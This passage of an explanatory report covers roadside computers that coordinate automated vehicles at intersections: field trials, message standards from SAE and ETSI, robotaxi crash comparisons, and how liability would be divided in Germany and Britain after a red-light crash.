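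*Towards Mode-Balanced Intersection Control* (2026) presents a method that plans signal timings and CAV trajectories together with speed advice for cyclists. Roadside sensors measure each cyclist's position and speed. The lights include an amber phase for cyclists and an all-red period so that people can clear the intersection. But all the motor vehicles are automated, cyclists have their own lane, and the model assumes that cyclists can always overtake and never obstruct one another.

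The white-phase version with pedestrians is closer to mixed traffic because it includes human drivers, although their vehicles have radio links. The system plans the "walk" and "don't walk" signals together with the traffic lights and the CAVs' movements. According to NC State University, raising the CAV share reduced average delay at the intersection by up to 27 percent, and average delay fell for both pedestrians and drivers.

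## How far has this got on real roads, and who answers for a failure?

Almost all results so far come from simulations or model cars. Only a few groups have used a roadside computer to guide full-size automated cars, and only two projects, both German, appear to have done so in ordinary traffic.

The Ulm group drove three prototype connected automated vehicles in public traffic at a junction without lights. The cars carried out cooperative manoeuvres under both the planner that compares manoeuvres and the learned coordinator. The coordinating computer sent only time windows for the conflict zones, and each car planned its own trajectory.

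The other project went further. Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues, in *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, describe a test at Tostmannplatz, a large intersection with traffic lights in Braunschweig. They presented it in June 2026 as the first time anywhere that a roadside computer had prescribed full trajectories to cars on public urban roads. It worked like this:

1. Each of two research cars approached under its own control. It broadcast its position, speed and size, a point further along its route, and whether it would accept outside instructions.
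2. The roadside computer combined this with data from cameras, radar and lidar, predicted how everyone else would move, and planned a trajectory for each CAV.
3. The car checked the trajectory and followed it if it passed. It also kept a backup trajectory of its own in case the messages stopped.
4. After the crossing, the car's own system took over again.

The median delay between a car reporting its position and receiving a trajectory was 49 ms. The longest was 69 ms, in which a car at 15 m/s would travel about 1 m. No trajectory messages were lost during the measurements, and the people on board, including the safety drivers, didn't notice the handovers.

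The driving data that Mizdrak and colleagues published from their road test come from two right turns, one from the west and one from the north, whose paths never meet. They tested four CAVs on conflicting paths only in simulation. On the road, the traffic lights stayed on and the planner obeyed them, so the computer didn't have to keep crossing streams apart by itself. Conditions were favourable, and nobody deliberately interrupted the radio link or hid a vehicle from the sensors. The test therefore shows that a car can follow a roadside computer's trajectory in real traffic, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a human driver does something unexpected.

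### Smaller trials

Ulm University's *Automated vehicles can also cooperate* reports a demonstration in April 2025 at the test junction in Lehr, a suburb of Ulm. A stationary vehicle blocked one lane, and a server instructed an oncoming automated car to give up its right of way so that another could get past. The project found that the server could plan this manoeuvre using only the cars' own sensors, without the cameras on the lamp posts.

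In the Tokyo campus trial, the roadside computer took over the car's steering and speed within a 25 m radius. Yu and colleagues used one real car and simulated the other, partly because two real cars would have endangered the many pedestrians. Besides the 42 ms for a decision, they measured about 29 ms for detecting the surroundings, 8.5 ms for sending a message and another 100 ms for the car to respond. At 15 m/s, a car would travel 2.7 m in the total of about 180 ms and another 18.75 m while braking to a stop at 6 m/s², so a 25 m zone would leave little to spare.

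| Test | Automated cars | What the computer sent | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm drives | 3 | Time windows | Public junction without lights |
| Ulm demonstration, 2025 | 2 | Instructions for passing a blocked lane | Test junction in a suburb |
| Braunschweig | 2 | Full trajectories | Public intersection with lights |
| Tokyo | 1 real, 1 virtual | Steering and speed commands | University campus |

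None of these tests could measure a crash rate. Two or three cars, driven for a short time with people ready to intervene, would probably have no collisions even if the system were many times more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

Model cars allow riskier experiments. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, the coordinator resumed its usual priority order for the remaining connected and automated vehicles once the human-driven vehicle had crossed. However, the vehicles moved at 0.5 m/s, a speed at which braking late does little harm.

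### Informing and commanding

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides cooperation between vehicles and their surroundings into four classes. The examples apply these classes to the crossing with five vehicles.

| Class | What the message contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | The present situation | A roadside camera's data on the car from the east |
| B: intent sharing | A planned movement | The CAV from the north will turn left |
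| C: agreement seeking | A proposal that vehicles can refuse | The CAV from the south could slow down and let it turn |
| D: prescriptive | An instruction | The exact trajectory for the CAV from the south |

Classes A and B inform a vehicle, and class D commands it. The Ulm planner is closest to class C, because a CAV may reject the planner's instructions. The Braunschweig trial tested class D.

Most systems in use today belong to classes A and B, according to Mizdrak and colleagues. Traffic signals broadcast their colour, their timing and a map of the lanes, and roadside sensors broadcast lists of the vehicles and pedestrians they detect. No public intersection appears to command vehicles as a regular service.

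The main national programmes differ in how much they build at the roadside. In China, traffic authorities are installing roadside computers that process sensor data and make some traffic decisions on the spot. *Mode 0* (2026) reports that the telecoms company China Unicom also has its own roadside computers. Where both kinds serve the same intersection, they have no standard way to work together, and separate agreements would be impractical for thousands of intersections. The hardware for a coordinator may therefore be in place well before anyone has decided who would run it.

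Japan's programme relies more on carmakers. Chiang (2026), in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*, reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems at a trade show, combining onboard equipment with cloud data, sensors and communications. These exhibits are better evidence of the companies' plans than of what is on the road.

European work has mostly been done through publicly funded trials. PoDIUM, the project behind the 2025 Ulm demonstration, had a budget of more than €12 million and also ran tests in Italy and Spain. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation set a target of equipping a quarter of the signalised intersections in the country's 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028. The equipment would let signals and vehicles exchange data, but would not by itself control either.

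### Robotaxis manage without one

Driverless taxis carry passengers through ordinary intersections with no coordinator. Waymo, the largest US operator, compared more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with human driving and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes, Fortune reported in November 2026.

An independent IIHS study of crash records from 2021 to 2024 gives a somewhat lower estimate. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would typically report to the police (Walford, 2026, *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*). The two estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different crashes and periods.

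The IIHS researchers had to do a lot of work to make the comparison fair, because human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even minor scrapes. About a quarter of the companies' reports didn't belong in the data, for example because the automation was off. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

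These results are the best argument against coordinators. A robotaxi works at every intersection in its service area without anyone installing equipment there, and its usefulness doesn't depend on how many others are on the road. A coordinator helps only where a city has built one, and its gains depend on CAVs meeting other CAVs. If a robotaxi already avoids 68 percent of crashes, even a perfect coordinator could prevent only the remaining 32 percent, and many of those presumably happen away from intersections.

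The usual reply is that a car can't see round corners. Yu and colleagues point to Japan, where narrow streets and dense housing create many blind spots. They cite a newspaper report that the rate of deaths and injuries among pedestrians and cyclists was 1.8 times higher on roads narrower than 5.5 m than on wider ones.

A careful automated car can handle a blind corner by slowing down. If someone could emerge 10 m ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time from about 8.4 m/s. If a roadside sensor showed that the hidden street was empty, the car could pass at 15 m/s. The sensor would mainly save time here, though it would also help when a cyclist rode out too late for any car to stop.

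But the car needs only information for this, and the roadside computer doesn't have to control it. The Tokyo trial is a rare attempt to separate the effect of information from that of control. The cars received the same roadside sensor data in both versions, but in one they planned their own driving and in the other the roadside computer controlled them.

| | Own planning | Roadside control |
|---|---|---|
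| Distance from the pedestrian after stopping | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent waiting | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time to pass | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination. However, the two versions also used different driving software, so the difference may instead have arisen because the roadside program was better at braking early. Installing the roadside program in the car would test this.

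A car also can't know what other road users intend. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, reports that road users drive more slowly and wait for larger gaps because they can't observe one another's routes. CAVs could solve this by broadcasting where they are going, which produced a large part of the benefit in the Ulm simulations. Human drivers send no such message to a coordinator or a robotaxi.

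ERTICO's *PoDIUM concludes after three years of innovation in connected and automated driving* claims that automated driving needs both physical and digital infrastructure to be safe and efficient. Waymo's record is evidence against the claim about safety, at least in the cities it serves. The claim about efficiency is stronger, because a robotaxi that drives safely by itself still has to wait at a red light when the cross street is empty.

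### Standards for the messages

Vehicles from different makers can follow a coordinator only if they use the same messages. The most advanced effort to standardize these messages is SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186), a standard published in 2023. But it defines protocols between vehicles, so it doesn't provide what a roadside coordinator would need.

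ETSI is working on its own specification, TS 103 561. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) cites a January 2025 draft, version 0.0.9, and *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) still describes standardisation as under way. ETSI's preparatory study for the specification, from 2024, covers roadside units as well as vehicles.

One of the study's examples is a left turn across oncoming traffic. The roadside unit sends an oncoming vehicle a request to slow down, and the turning vehicle waits until its own sensors detect a large enough gap. If the oncoming vehicle does not comply or the message is lost, the turning vehicle waits for the next gap. It could save time by starting to move before the gap opened, but its safety would then depend on the other vehicle slowing down as agreed.

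The study proposes that a sender must get special permission from a relevant authority before sending prescriptive messages. It notes that a red light is already a kind of prescriptive message. It sketches several levels of obligation, with stopping a vehicle for the police at the top. Managing local traffic, which is what an intersection coordinator does, is lower and might be only advisory. A vehicle could refuse an instruction but might have to record why.

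Much remains open:

- According to *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, neither the SAE nor the ETSI work specifies how a vehicle should choose which other vehicle to cooperate with.
- Vehicles change their radio identity from time to time, and a change in the middle of a manoeuvre could disrupt it. ETSI lists this as a problem to solve.
- ETSI's study breaks the delay between sensing and acting into steps, but sets no maximum for the total.

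Older standards cover functional safety, which concerns the dangers that arise when equipment malfunctions. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) applies to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It derives from IEC 61508, a general standard that would be the natural starting point for a roadside computer. ETSI cites both standards.

A coordinator doesn't fully fit either. Its roadside half is outside the scope of ISO 26262, yet its output directs a car. It can also cause a crash without malfunctioning, if it wrongly predicts that a driver will stop. A newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers such hazards, but also for vehicles. Someone would still have to decide how much of the safety target the roadside computer must meet and how much the car must meet by checking the computer's instructions.

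### Who pays when a driver runs the red light?

Suppose the crossing with five vehicles has traffic lights and a coordinator that prescribes trajectories. The driver of the car from the east runs a red light. The CAV from the south, following the coordinator's trajectory, hits the car, and a passenger in the CAV is injured. Under ETSI's study, the vehicle would remain responsible for its own manoeuvres throughout, but that is a design principle and wouldn't bind a court.

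Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for injuries it causes in operation, whoever or whatever was driving. The only exception is force majeure. The passenger could therefore claim from either keeper's insurer, and the two insurers would then divide the cost according to how much each vehicle contributed to the crash.

The driver from the east would normally bear most or all of the cost, since running a red light is a serious fault. The CAV's keeper would owe the other side nothing if even the greatest care could not have prevented the crash. Even if the crash was avoidable, a court could decide that the driver's fault was serious enough for the keeper to owe nothing. But if the CAV's sensors had detected the other car when the CAV was 30 m from the point of collision, it could have stopped from 15 m/s even with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.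 If it kept going because it was following the coordinator's trajectory, the crash would be hard to call unavoidable, and a court would have a reason to leave the keeper with part of the cost.

Suppose the damage is €100,000 and a court assigns 80 percent to the driver from the east and 20 percent to the CAV. The driver's insurer would bear €80,000 and the CAV's insurer €20,000. The CAV's insurer could then try to recover its share from the others:

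- **The person in the CAV.** German law allows someone using an automated driving system to look away from the road, but they must take over when the system asks or when the need is obvious. A crash that develops in two seconds gives them little chance, so a claim would probably fail. A driverless CAV has no such person.
- **The vehicle maker.** A CAV that accepted a trajectory without checking it against its own sensors could count as a defective product. The maker might answer that the CAV did check, and that the other car appeared too late.
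- **The coordinator's supplier.** The supplier would be exposed if its software had lost track of a car that the roadside sensors had detected. It might also be exposed if everything had worked as designed. Red-light running is common enough that a coordinator which sent CAVs across immediately after a change to red could itself be defective.
- **The road authority.** A claimant would usually have to show that officials had breached a duty through their own fault, for example by leaving a broken sensor in service.

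A new EU directive on product liability, 2024/2853, will soon make it easier to claim against the supplier. It expressly treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so coordinators already installed fall under the older rules. It also excludes damage to property used only for business, so a taxi company couldn't use it to claim for a wrecked taxi.

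The closest precedent for the road authority's liability concerns ordinary traffic lights. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held an authority liable, without proof of fault, after a malfunction had shown green to conflicting directions. The decision rested on a statute of one state, North Rhine-Westphalia. Like a green light, a trajectory sent by radio to a single car is an instruction to go, but whether a court would treat it the same way is untested. The comparison is also weaker because the lights were correct in the failure considered here.

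Great Britain makes the insurer liable first, instead of the keeper. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an approved automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then pursue whoever was responsible. The Act also applies if the vehicle was only partly to blame. Under the Act as passed in 2018, a vehicle is driving itself when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A roadside computer isn't an individual, so a CAV under a coordinator's control would probably still qualify. If the red-light runner was entirely to blame, the Act wouldn't apply, and the passenger would claim from that driver's insurer as usual.

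A British road authority might be harder to sue for doing nothing than for sending a bad instruction. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords refused to hold a council liable for failing to paint a warning on the road. The case may offer an authority less protection if a coordinator directs a CAV into another car's path, because that is more than a failure to warn.

In both countries, the later claims would depend on records of what each computer had detected and when. Germany requires keepers of driverless vehicles to store data about accidents, including commands sent to the vehicle from outside. These data could prove that the CAV had received the trajectory. The CAV's insurer would need the coordinator's log to find out whether the coordinator had detected the car from the east before sending the trajectory. The road authority or the supplier would probably hold that log.
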